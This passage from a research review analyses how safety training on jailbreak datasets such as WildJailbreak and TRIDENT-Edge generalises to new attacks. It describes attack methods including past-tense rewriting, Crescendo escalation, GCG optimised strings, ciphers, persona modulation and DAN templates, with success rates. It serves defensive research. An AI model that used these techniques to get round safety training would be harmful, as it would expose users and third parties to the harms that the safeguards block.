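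The experiment shows that a model can learn from a few hundred examples to refuse harmful requests that use one new tactic, including requests it hasn't seen. It doesn't show whether the model would also refuse requests that use similar tactics. A simple check would have been to try future-tense requests on the model trained to refuse past-tense ones.

Past-tense examples may not be strictly necessary either. *Self-Jailbreaking* tested a reasoning model whose safety training used only plain requests. Past-tense rewrites still often worked on it, as did an attack in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply, but both worked substantially less often than on the model without this training. Part of what a model learns from plain requests evidently carries over to tactics that the training left out.

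### Conversations, languages and encodings

WildJailbreak has a known gap in attacks that span several turns of a conversation, because its tactics all come from single exchanges. One such attack, Crescendo, begins with innocent questions about a subject and moves towards the harmful request in small steps.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on Llama 3 8B and on a version hardened with circuit breakers, a method that alters a model's internal processing to interrupt harmful replies. The researchers chose ten harmful objectives that both models refused when asked directly. An attacking model had 20 attempts at each, with up to ten turns per attempt and ten chances to back up and rephrase. Crescendo got past the defences of both models, and the paper concludes that circuit breakers do not generalise well to conversations.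 The researchers sometimes disagreed with the automatic scorer's jailbreak labels, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand as a check.

Crescendo chooses each message in response to the model's last reply, so this test combines a tactic missing from training with an attack that adapts to the model. Circuit breakers also work differently from SFT on a corpus of tactics. The result casts doubt on whether hardening a model against single prompts is enough, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against a model trained on WildJailbreak.

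*SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of harmful conversations, found that safety scores tend to hold steady for three or four turns and then fall sharply. A test that stops after one reply would miss this decline. The paper also argues that different families of attack exploit nearly independent weaknesses, so a model that resists role play may still fail when the user changes the topic or argues from a fallacy. If so, training on conversations that use one of these tactics may do little against the others.

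The evidence that jailbreaks work in other languages is weaker than many published success rates suggest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Requests in languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looks for stock refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a language model with stricter instructions. A phrase-matching judge is likely to count a muddled reply, or a refusal in an unfamiliar language, as a success. High success rates from such a judge therefore do little to contradict the earlier evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages.

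WildJailbreak probably also lacks encodings, which disguise a request in a cipher or an altered spelling, because WildTeaming used a small model to select its prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that refusal training carries over to some encodings, so an encoding missing from the dataset won't necessarily work as an attack. A fair test would first check that the model can answer harmless requests in the same encoding, since a model that can't read a cipher will look safe until its developers release a more capable version.

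Nguyen and colleagues also sent each harmful request unchanged 100 times. Half of the requests got at least one harmful reply, by the stricter judge's count. Any attack that makes many attempts should therefore be compared with the same number of plain requests, because some of its success may come from repetition alone.

### Optimised strings

The most thorough comparison of SFT with other safety training, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), tests optimised strings. It uses GCG, which appends a short string to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps parts of the string to make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. GCG requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it applies mainly to open models. Meade, Patel and Reddy searched for 20-token strings using 25 requests, usually for up to 24 hours, and measured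 how much a string raised the share of requests that drew a harmful reply.

Models with only SFT as safety training refused most plain requests, but this attack quickly got them to comply. After 100 search steps, its strings had raised the success rate on several of these models by at least 40 percentage points. They had not raised it at all on Llama 2-chat 7B and a version of Starling 7B, both of which had also been trained on human preferences between replies or a similar signal.

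One of the SFT models was trained on Llama 2-chat's replies. It was almost as safe as Llama 2-chat on plain requests, but it was among the models that broke within the first 100 steps. It had learned to refuse without becoming as robust as Llama 2-chat. Both main tactic datasets may have the same problem, since their refusals also come from other models. The original WildJailbreak experiment applied SFT to a base model, as Meade and colleagues did with several of theirs, so one would expect similar weaknesses. But Meade and colleagues' models had little or no deliberate training on jailbreak tactics, and training on WildJailbreak might make a model somewhat more robust.

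Strings copied from one model to another help separate the two causes of failure, because a copied string is new to the target but has not been fitted to it. Meade and colleagues tried strings from 21 sets of source models and reported the best result for each target. Copied strings often worked on some SFT models, including one trained with a few hundred safety examples, but almost never on Llama 2-chat 7B or Starling. Those SFT models were therefore vulnerable to the tactic even without fitting, and searching for strings on the model itself made the attack even more effective.

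Preference training does not fully explain the difference. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with SFT and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Both versions broke equally fast. The researchers suggest that the small model or limited data may have made the preference training less effective. Human testers had also attacked several of the robust models extensively during development.

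Their measurements may exaggerate the danger because the judge, Llama Guard, checked whether a reply contained harmful content but not whether it would help with the request.

Resistance to optimised strings also doesn't guarantee resistance to other searches. Llama 2-chat 7B resisted GCG for the first 100 steps, but Rainbow Teaming reached a 92% attack success rate on the same model with readable prompts. A developer who tests only one kind of adaptive attack could therefore conclude that the model is robust or that it is vulnerable, depending on the attack.

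### Weak points that differ between models

If gaps in the training data were the only cause of failure, models with the same data should fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 base models with a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The training included WildJailbreak, two other safety datasets and a stage of DPO.

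Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreaks 20 times. Chang and colleagues recorded how often the model failed to refuse each one. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt.

| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining text, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
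| Different pretraining text and run | 0.779 |

Rerunning the safety training made almost no difference to which jailbreaks worked, but rerunning pretraining on the same text had a much larger effect, with only the random starting point and data order changed. Two developers could therefore use the same data for both pretraining and safety training and still release models with noticeably different weaknesses.

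An attacker has a reason to search on the target itself, because the best jailbreak template often differs between models. In a test of 91 templates, the best template for one model was also the best for a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the models shared a base model. The match between template and request also mattered. After Chang and colleagues subtracted each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, the contrast between models with the same base and models with different bases grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

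The models still share much of the weakness. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only 7% less often on a model from another run. An attacker who cannot query the target can therefore still get good results with attacks developed on another model, at least when the models are this similar. The models are far smaller than commercial chatbots. The study also counted refusals, so some of the other replies may have been harmless.

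The results complicate both coverage and local learning, since every model was trained on the same WildJailbreak examples. They make most sense if closeness to a training example depends on the model. Each pretraining run may produce somewhat different internal representations, so a jailbreak could be close to the refusal examples in one model and farther from them in another.

### Refusal and distance from the training examples

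Local learning implies that a model's resistance should weaken as attacks get farther from its training prompts. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Paul Wang, 2026), presented at a seminar in May 2026, describes a design for measuring this. The design fine-tunes each of three models on 47 WildJailbreak prompts with many close neighbours among the corpus's roughly 80,000 attacks, then tests it on 2,999 prompts at various distances from the training prompts. The models are versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger model judges their replies.

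The design measures distance with each model's own embeddings, reduced to fewer dimensions. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that weak points vary with the pretraining run. It also keeps researchers from judging distance after the fact, as long as they fix the distances before testing.

If the benefit of training fell steeply with distance, that would support local learning. If refusals increased about as much for distant prompts as for near ones, the model may have learned something more general, or it may just have become more likely to refuse everything. Testing harmless prompts at the same distances would show which had happened. All three models can already refuse many harmful requests, so the useful measure is how much each prompt's refusal rate changes after fine-tuning.

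Distance between embeddings also mixes differences in subject with differences in tactic. Two prompts about hacking may be close because they share a subject, even if one uses role play and the other a false claim of authority, while two role plays about different crimes may be farther apart. Comparing prompts that make the same request with different tactics, and prompts that use the same tactic for different requests, would show which kind of distance matters. If the test prompts all come from WildJailbreak, even the distant ones share phrasing typical of the generator, so testing a wider range would require attacks from other sources.

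### When does a tactic count as new?

Supporters of coverage can reply that many supposedly new attacks, such as past-tense rewriting, reuse old tactics. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that Crescendo conversations sometimes ended with a question about how people made something in the past. One of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles, the historical scenario, is also closely related. On this account, the models of 2024 failed because their developers hadn't collected tactics widely enough, and a better corpus would have included past-tense rewriting.

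The reply is plausible but easy to stretch too far. A published tactic may still be missing from a given model's training data, and no attack is new if it is described broadly enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion place past-tense rewriting in an existing category, along with rare languages and encodings, for attacks whose wording refusal training does not extend to. If a corpus with a few ciphers counted as covering that whole category, no test could refute the coverage view. Its supporters need to state beforehand which attacks a corpus should protect against.

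Automatic checks for novelty catch only some kinds of overlap. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that shared too many eight-word sequences with the training data. This filter catches copied prompts but would miss a paraphrase of the same trick.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, tried to test detection on both new wording and new tactics. It selected 412 prompts from WildJailbreak that shared few two-word sequences with the detector's training set, WildGuardMix, and whose strategies were supposedly absent from that set. A simpler detector, included for comparison, scored 94.2 on the full test and 90.1 on these prompts, a small drop that would be encouraging if the strategies really were new. The prompts may well have used unfamiliar wording, but it is hard to believe that fictional framing, which the paper gives as one of the strategies, was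 absent from WildGuardMix. That training set draws on WildChat, one of the two collections of logs in which WildTeaming found that fictitious scenarios were the most common tactic.

In a more convincing study, researchers would choose a tactic before training, such as claims of authority, and use both a classifier and human readers to find every WildJailbreak prompt that contains it. They would then train one model without those prompts and another on the full range of tactics, keeping the number of examples and the underlying requests the same. If both models resisted claims of authority equally well, the other tactics would have been enough to teach the defence. TRIDENT trains models on single tactics rather than leaving one out.

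The tactic could still have appeared in the base model's pretraining data, since people discuss jailbreaks all over the web. The pretraining text of the models in Chang and colleagues' study is public, so researchers could search it for the tactic. Researchers could also invent a tactic, such as a code with randomly chosen symbols whose rules the prompt explains. Its exact form would almost certainly be absent from any training data, although the general idea of a code would not be.

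Such an experiment would need several base models from separate pretraining runs. Safety training on a single base model gives very consistent results, so even a small difference between two corpora should be visible. But whether a particular tactic works varies enough between pretraining runs that a difference found in one model might not exist in another.

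## Whether variety of tactics causes the gain

WildJailbreak differs from older safety data in more ways than its wide range of tactics, which supporters of broad tactic coverage credit for its gains. A fair test would change only the range of tactics.

### The experiment that would answer the question

Suppose researchers have $N$ harmful requests $r_i$, each with a fixed safe reply $y_i$, and a pool of $K$ tactics. They rewrite each request with one tactic $t_i$ from the pool, which gives the training set

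$$D_K=\{(a(r_i,t_i),\,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},\qquad t_i\in\{1,\dots,K\}$$

where $a(r,t)$ is request $r$ disguised with tactic $t$. They train one copy of a model on $D_K$ and another on $D_1$, which uses a single tactic throughout, then compare attack success rates. They should repeat the single-tactic run with each tactic in the pool, because some tactics may teach a model more than others.

Training on a variety of tactics could help in two ways. A mixed set contains more of the tactics attackers will use (inclusion), and practice on several tactics might also help a model resist tactics outside the set (transfer). Hardly anyone doubts that inclusion helps, but measuring transfer requires test attacks whose tactics appear in none of the training sets.

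The prompts in both sets should also be equally hard for the model before training. Otherwise, a mixed set might improve safety more than a single-tactic set because its attacks are harder rather than because they are more varied.

### How TRIDENT-Edge is made

TRIDENT is the published study closest to this design. Wu and colleagues started with 14 categories of harm and used an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B to generate scenarios for each, then characters who might appear in them. They used the same model to write harmful requests in each character's voice. They then removed requests that Llama Guard classified as safe and used a similarity filter to remove near-duplicates. The remaining 26,311 requests, paired with safe replies, form TRIDENT-Core, which has no deliberate jailbreak tactics.

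TRIDENT-Edge adds the tactics. The program rewrites each request with six published methods:

- Cipher encoding puts the request into a code that the model must decipher.
- Code injection hides it inside an innocent-looking piece of program code.
- Low-resource translation puts it into a less common language.
- Past-tense rewriting turns it into a question about the past.
- Persona modulation fits it to a particular character or personality.
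- ReNeLLM applies several changes at once, including paraphrase, misspelling and a new sentence structure.

The program then picks one of the six versions at random and uses it if it gets past Llama 3.1 8B's defences. TRIDENT-Edge contains 18,773 examples made this way.

GPT-4o mini wrote the replies from a template, so each one identifies what is harmful about the request, responds sympathetically and suggests something constructive. They are more specific than stock refusals, which Wang and colleagues blame for shallow learning.

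### The matched ablation

For the tactic ablation, Wu and colleagues made three training sets from the same sample of TRIDENT-Core requests. They rewrote every request in the past tense for the first set and applied ReNeLLM to every request for the second. The third set contained the TRIDENT-Edge versions of the requests, with all six methods represented. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set.

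GPT-4o mini scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. Only replies with a score of 5 counted towards the ASR, so the figures leave out replies that were harmful but not extremely so.

| Test | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | TRIDENT-Edge mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench with persona modulation | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
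| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (in Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The mix did best on six tests and tied with ReNeLLM on SC-Safety. Its largest advantage was on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that the researchers disguised with persona modulation. Past-tense training gave no protection there, and ReNeLLM training lowered the rate by only eight points.

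However, persona modulation is one of the six methods in the mix, so the 9% is for a tactic the model had trained on. The single-tactic models provide better evidence about transfer, because neither had trained on persona modulation. ReNeLLM training transferred slightly and past-tense training did not transfer at all, although both figures depend on a single comparison.

DAN and JailbreakV, two collections of jailbreaks from other sources, are better tests of how well training on the mix transfers. The mix beat ReNeLLM by six points on DAN and five on JailbreakV, and beat past tense by ten and nine. Some of this advantage may still come from the mix including similar attacks, since DAN templates often give the model a character to play, much as persona modulation does.

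The past-tense XSTest result is harder to explain. A model trained only on past-tense requests complied with 12% of these prompts, while the model trained on the mix complied with 3%. If the six methods have roughly equal shares, the mix contains only a sixth as many past-tense examples. Having more of these examples would favour the past-tense model, so something else must have helped the model trained on the mix. Variety may improve learning even on familiar tactics, or the mix may have had a different advantage.

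TRIDENT's ablation on types of harm had a more predictable result. Wu and colleagues compared a model trained on two categories of harm with one trained on all 14. The narrower model did slightly better on the two categories it was trained on and worse on the others. If tactics worked the same way, the past-tense model should have done best on past-tense requests.

### Difficulty and wording as rival explanations

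TRIDENT-Edge's most likely other advantage is its success filter, which kept only rewrites that jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the researchers then trained. The description of the ablation mentions no such filter for the past-tense and ReNeLLM sets, so those sets probably contain many prompts that the model would already refuse and could learn little from.

TRIDENT's own attack results suggest that the filter has a large effect. The researchers tested each method alone, and then the finished TRIDENT-Edge prompts, on several models they had not used for filtering.

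| Model attacked | Six methods separately | Average of the six | TRIDENT-Edge prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 27% to 42% | 34% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29% to 44% | 38% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% to 48% | 38% | 83% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that combining diverse tactics makes attacks more effective, but each TRIDENT-Edge prompt uses only one of the six methods. A random mixture of the methods should succeed about as often as their average and can't be expected to beat the best one. The rise from 34% to 81% on Llama 3.0 must therefore come mostly from the filter. This rise also shows that prompts chosen to beat one model succeed much more often against others.

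Wording may also explain the gain. In a separate ablation, Wu and colleagues trained models on 3,000 plain TRIDENT-Core requests and on two less varied sets of the same size. They made one set by having a model rewrite requests in simpler vocabulary, and the other by picking requests that resembled one another. Training on the original requests gave the lowest ASR on all seven tests. On plain AdvBench, ASR was 14%, compared with 27% for the simplified requests and 23% for the similar ones.

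These sets contained no deliberate jailbreak tactics, so varied wording can evidently help without them. The six jailbreak methods also change wording drastically, since a cipher, a piece of code and a translation have almost no words in common. The three sets in the tactic ablation shared the same underlying requests, but the wording of the finished prompts must have varied much more in the mixed set than in the past-tense set. Adding tactics without also adding varied wording would be difficult in an experiment, because a tactic consists partly of particular wording.

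The ablation therefore supports the claim that a mixed, filtered set works better than a single-method set that was apparently unfiltered. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the mixing. Two single-method sets are also too few to represent all six methods, and ReNeLLM already contains several tricks.

### TRIDENT and WildJailbreak at equal size

Wu and colleagues also compared TRIDENT-Edge with six other datasets, including WildJailbreak, which they call WildBreak. The smallest dataset had about 3,000 prompts, so they took 3,000 harmful prompts from each and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each sample. The comparison includes AART, a dataset of machine-written harmful requests that its makers did not design around jailbreak tactics. Three language-processing specialists also rated the models' replies without knowing which dataset each model had been trained on.

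| Test | AART | WildJailbreak | TRIDENT-Edge | WildJailbreak, human ratings | TRIDENT-Edge, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 2% | 9% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| XSTest in the past tense | 11% | 8% | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| AdvBench with persona modulation | 15% | 14% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| BaseBench | 2% | 8% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| EdgeBench | 34% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| StrongREJECT | 10% | 7% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
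| SC-Safety | 13% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

BaseBench contains requests from AART and three other older datasets, and EdgeBench contains prompts from TRIDENT-Edge. Wu and colleagues report that TRIDENT-Edge lowered ASR by 20% compared with the best alternative. The 20% is a relative reduction, not a difference in percentage points. By GPT-4o mini's scores, the unweighted average ASR over the seven tests is 10.4% for WildJailbreak and 7.3% for TRIDENT-Edge. By the human ratings, the averages are 10.0% and 7.9%.

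GPT-4o mini rated WildJailbreak two points better than TRIDENT-Edge on both StrongREJECT and SC-Safety. The human raters reversed both results, but they also reversed TRIDENT-Edge's five-point lead on past-tense XSTest. Only the HarmBench gap is both large and consistent between the judges. The other differences are small enough that a different judge, or perhaps another training run, could change which dataset does better.

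Three of the tests also favour TRIDENT-Edge. EdgeBench comes from the same generator as TRIDENT-Edge's training data, and that data includes the tactics used in the other two, past-tense rewriting and persona modulation. WildJailbreak still scored within six points of TRIDENT-Edge on all three tests under both sets of ratings.

By the researchers' own measure, TRIDENT-Edge's tactics are about as varied as WildJailbreak's. The researchers used *WildTeaming at Scale*'s method to estimate how often each of ten common tactics appears in each dataset. The ten shares add up to an average of 2.8 of these tactics per prompt for WildJailbreak and 2.6 for TRIDENT-Edge, and WildJailbreak has the higher share for six of the ten. The measure probably misses some of TRIDENT-Edge's variety, since none of the ten tactics specifically covers translation. But if the measure is roughly right, TRIDENT-Edge's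 advantage must come from something other than variety of tactics, such as the requests or the success filter.

Differences in the replies are unlikely to explain the result, because Wu and colleagues used the TRIDENT template to write replies for both sets of prompts. They treated WildJailbreak as a set of prompts without replies, although the published dataset includes them. Using the same template makes the comparison of prompts fairer, but it means the experiment did not test WildJailbreak as released, with its original refusals and harmless examples.

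The WildJailbreak sample may also have been unrepresentative. In TRIDENT's comparison of wording, WildJailbreak prompts average only 24 tokens, the shortest of all the datasets. That is about one sentence, which is hard to fit two to seven tactics into. The sample may include many plain requests from WildJailbreak's vanilla part, in which case the comparison understates how effective its recombined prompts are.

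The AART results are another reason to doubt the tactic ablation. The TRIDENT-Edge model has identical scores in both experiments on all five tests they share, so it is probably the same model, and the single-tactic models probably also trained on 3,000 examples. On AdvBench with persona modulation, the model trained on AART had an ASR of 15%, compared with 49% for past-tense training and 36% for ReNeLLM training. Human raters put the AART model at 23%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that training on harmful prompts that all use the same disguise can protect a model less than training on prompts with no deliberate disguise. The single-tactic sets may therefore have been unusually poor baselines, which would make the mix look better than it is.

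This fits the local-learning view. A model trained only on past-tense harmful requests may learn to refuse that form, while one trained on plain requests learns more about their subject matter. AART was much less useful against TRIDENT-Edge's own jailbreaks, where training on it gave an ASR of 34%, compared with 21% for WildJailbreak. Tactics in the training data do appear to matter for that kind of attack.

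Wu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which they had not used to filter the prompts. Gemma's ASR on AdvBench with persona modulation was 71% after training on WildJailbreak and 31% after training on TRIDENT-Edge. In the same order, its ASR was 49% and 18% on StrongREJECT, and Mistral's was 35% and 26% on AdvBench and 15% and 8% on StrongREJECT. The two datasets were almost equally good for Gemma on JailbreakV, the outside collection of jailbreaks, where its ASR was 26% and 24%. TRIDENT-Edge's benefit therefore doesn't depend on filtering against the model being trained. The filter could still be the cause, because prompts that jailbreak Llama 3.1 also jailbreak Mistral unusually often.

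### More styles with difficulty held constant

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, avoided TRIDENT's main confound and found little benefit from variety. Their dataset, Egida, applies 20 attack styles to 2,949 harmful requests. They trained on one group of styles and subjects and tested on another. The test styles, chosen partly because they were especially effective, were DAN, seven variants from the FuzzLLM method, and a version of ReNeLLM in which the model plays a teacher.

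For each of four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5, the researchers kept only training prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from that model, however many styles the set contained. They then trained the model with DPO, using the unsafe reply as the worse answer and a safe reply from another model as the better one.

Training on the full set of styles cut ASR on the unseen styles and subjects by 10 to 30 percentage points. To test whether variety caused this, the researchers trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 styles. More styles sometimes lowered ASR, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. They conclude that variety helps but "is not fundamental".

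This is the most direct evidence against the coverage prediction, because the test styles were mostly new and the prompts were selected for difficulty throughout. It is also hard to reconcile with a strict form of local learning, in which models learn only to recognise particular disguises, because one style should then have given little protection against nine others.

Several differences from TRIDENT could explain the disagreement. DPO shows the model both a good and a bad reply, so it may teach the model more about harm from each prompt than SFT would. The Egida models were also instruction-tuned and had already been through safety training, including DPO, so they had probably already learned to handle many tactics, whereas TRIDENT started from a model with little such training. Variety may matter most while a model is first learning to refuse disguised requests.

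The styles were not completely separated either, because the training styles included two other versions of ReNeLLM, one built around LaTeX (a typesetting language) and the other around Python code. A modest benefit can also exist without producing a statistically significant result, particularly when the effect differs between models. Egida's results make a large general effect of variety unlikely for models like these, but gains of the size TRIDENT found on DAN and JailbreakV remain possible.

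### Training on prompts from diversity-seeking generators

Some automated attackers aim for diversity directly. A common approach is to train a language model to write prompts, with a reward $R(x)$ for the harm that prompt $x$ draws from the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes this attacker towards the highest reward, and it often ends up repeating one successful prompt. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, instead train the attacker to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward:

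$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'}R(x')}$$

Two equally harmful prompts should then be equally likely, even if they have nothing else in common.

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used this method to attack Gemma 2B, then retrained the attacker on the best prompts it had found. They generated 1,024 prompts with each of six methods, had Gemma write refusals, and trained a separate copy of Gemma on each set. The copy trained on prompts from their full two-stage method was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. None of the other five copies could resist attacks from the full method.

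Lee and colleagues credit variety for the gain, but the training sets also differed greatly in how effective their prompts were. The full method's prompts had succeeded 85% of the time before safety training, while two simpler methods produced varied prompts that succeeded only 4% and 18% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98%, but with almost identical prompts. Comparing the full method with ordinary reinforcement learning does isolate variety to some extent, since both sets of prompts were highly effective. However, this comparison only shows that a thousand near-copies of one attack make poor training data, and no one would build a safety corpus that way.

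Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Stable-GFlowNet* that included Rainbow Teaming. The target was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small chat model. Each training set had 1,024 attacks, all paired with the same refusal, and some older harmful prompts. They counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts with similar meanings. Their method, S-GFN, is a more stable version of the GFlowNet approach. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker that other researchers had trained against eight models.

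| Source of training prompts | Distinct successful attacks | Success before training | ASR of GFlowNet attacks after training | ASR of Rainbow Teaming attacks after training | ASR of S-GFN attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GFlowNet | 18 | 94% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 22.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66% | 64.1% | 1.8% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% | 19.9% | 0.5% | 56.3% |
| S-GFN | 134 | 93% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

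S-GFN's prompts gave the best protection and were also the most varied, which Kwon and colleagues take as evidence that diversity helps. The other rows don't follow that pattern. Training on the original GFlowNet's prompts protected the model against S-GFN attacks much better than training on Jailbreak-R1's, although the GFlowNet prompts included only 18 distinct successful attacks and Jailbreak-R1's included 75. S-GFN and the original GFlowNet work in similar ways and probably produce similar prompts. The similarity between training and test attacks therefore apparently mattered more than variety, as we would expect if learning is local.

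Success rate doesn't explain the results by itself either. Rainbow Teaming's prompts had succeeded against the model nine times as often as Jailbreak-R1's, but Jailbreak-R1's more varied set gave better protection against both kinds of GFlowNet attack. One of the figures is unreliable, since the ASR of GFlowNet attacks on the model trained with Rainbow Teaming data varied by about 29 points between runs.

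The Rainbow Teaming row also shows how training on one source of attacks affects attacks from another, which the original experiment did not test. Training on Rainbow Teaming's attacks cut their success rate from 66.1% to 1.8%, but the success rate of S-GFN attacks fell only from 92.6% to 83.2%. Kwon and colleagues argue that Rainbow Teaming's attacks fail against defended models because they are confined to a fixed grid of styles and subjects. The same limit may make them less useful as training data. The target model is far smaller than Llama 2-chat 7B and initially had weaker defences, so the same training might transfer better on a larger model.

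All of these generators write their own harmful requests as well as the wording around them, so their prompts vary in both subject and tactics. Neither study can therefore show the effect of varying the tactics alone.

### Choosing tactics for the training set

Developers who recombine tactics also have to decide how often to use each one. WildJailbreak uses tactics from the 500 most common clusters in the chat logs, but there appears to be no published experiment comparing a model trained on tactics sampled equally with one trained on tactics sampled by frequency.

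A simple model gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose attackers use tactic $t$ with probability $p_t$, and training on $n_t$ examples leaves an ASR proportional to $n_t^{-\beta}$ for that tactic, with no transfer to others. The best way to divide a fixed number of examples is then

$$n_t\propto p_t^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

which lies between equal shares and shares in proportion to use. In the logs, fictitious scenarios are about nine times as common as orders to ignore earlier instructions. If $\beta$ is 1, they should get three times as many examples. The formula applies to a population of users with fixed habits. An attacker who looks for the weakest tactic would make equal protection more important, and transfer between tactics would favour whichever ones teach the model most about the rest.

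There also appears to be no training experiment on the number of tactics per prompt. *WildTeaming at Scale* varied this number only to see how well the prompts worked as attacks. It also tested including one particular tactic, supplying the opening line of the reply, in every selection. This cut the average number of attempts needed to jailbreak Vicuna from 3.42 to 2.46 and raised the average rate of finding one to five distinct successes from 80.5% to 86.8%. The same rule could still make training data worse, because a model could easily learn to refuse based on a tactic that appears in every harmful prompt.

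The comparison between TRIDENT-Edge and WildJailbreak doesn't settle whether variety of tactics causes the gain. TRIDENT applies one method to each request and WildJailbreak assigns several tactics, but by TRIDENT's count the finished prompts in both datasets contain similar numbers of common tactics.

Success filtering has more indirect evidence behind it than the other two choices, though no published study seems to have trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same set. Filtering also changes the mix of tactics, since methods that work better on the filtering model supply more of the surviving prompts. Two developers who use the same tactics and the same rule but filter on different models could therefore end up with noticeably different corpora. Based on TRIDENT's attack results, if developers tried all six methods equally often on Llama 3.0 8B and kept the successes, past-tense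 prompts would make up about 21% of the set. On Qwen 2.5 7B, they would make up 8%, and code injection would supply 27%.

Researchers could separate the effects of filtering and variety by using TRIDENT's program to build four training sets from the same requests and replies. Two sets would use a single method and two would use all six, and only one set in each pair would be filtered for success. The researchers would have to keep only requests for which every method had produced a suitable prompt, and rebalance the filtered mix so that the six methods had equal shares. They would then need to test the four models on a tactic absent from all the sets. Persona modulation would be a good choice if they removed it from the mix, since the test would show how much of the fall to 9% depended on training on it.

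## How much data is needed and in what mix

TRIDENT compared datasets at 3,000 examples each, while the main WildJailbreak model was trained on 200,000. Other WildJailbreak models were trained on much smaller samples or on only some of the dataset's four parts, and their results are the best available evidence on how much of the data was necessary.

### The scaling experiment

For this experiment, *WildTeaming at Scale* added between 2,000 and 60,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones, using only half of the filtered general mix to reduce computation. Each WildJailbreak sample drew equally from the dataset's four parts, so the smallest sample had only about 500 adversarial harmful prompts. Every model started from the base Llama 2 7B model.

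*WildTeaming at Scale* scores these models by a "satisfactory response rate", which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless prompts:

$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\mathrm{ASR})+(1-R)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that gives a harmful reply to every harmful prompt and refuses nothing. A model with an ASR of 10% still scores 95% if it never refuses a harmless prompt.

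| WildJailbreak examples | New WildJailbreak prompts, ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Combined score on these two | DAN templates, ASR | Plain HarmBench requests, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0.4% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 33.7% | 6.9% |
| 4,000 | 11.1% | 4.4% | 92.3% | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 95.2% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 95.9% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
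| 40,000 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 96.6% | 12.3% | 4.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 97.3% | 14.3% | 2.5% |

The first 2,000 examples produced about 90% of the fall in ASR on new WildJailbreak prompts and 93% of the fall on plain requests, but only 68% of the fall on DAN templates. Resistance to outside jailbreaks therefore took more data, and it stopped improving at around 40,000 examples. The main model, trained on 200,000 examples, had an ASR of 14.0% on DAN templates.

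The paper concludes that a model needs up to 60,000 examples to score above 95%. That was simply the largest sample in the series, and on adversarial prompts the score passed 95% at 10,000. The definition doesn't name the tests behind the score for plain prompts. If they were HarmBench's standard requests and XSTest's safe prompts, the score rose from 92.8% with 2,000 examples to 94.6% with 60,000. More data could hardly raise it further, because the models refused 7% to 9% of XSTest's safe prompts at every size, including zero. (The appendix has the headings of the two XSTest columns the wrong way round.)

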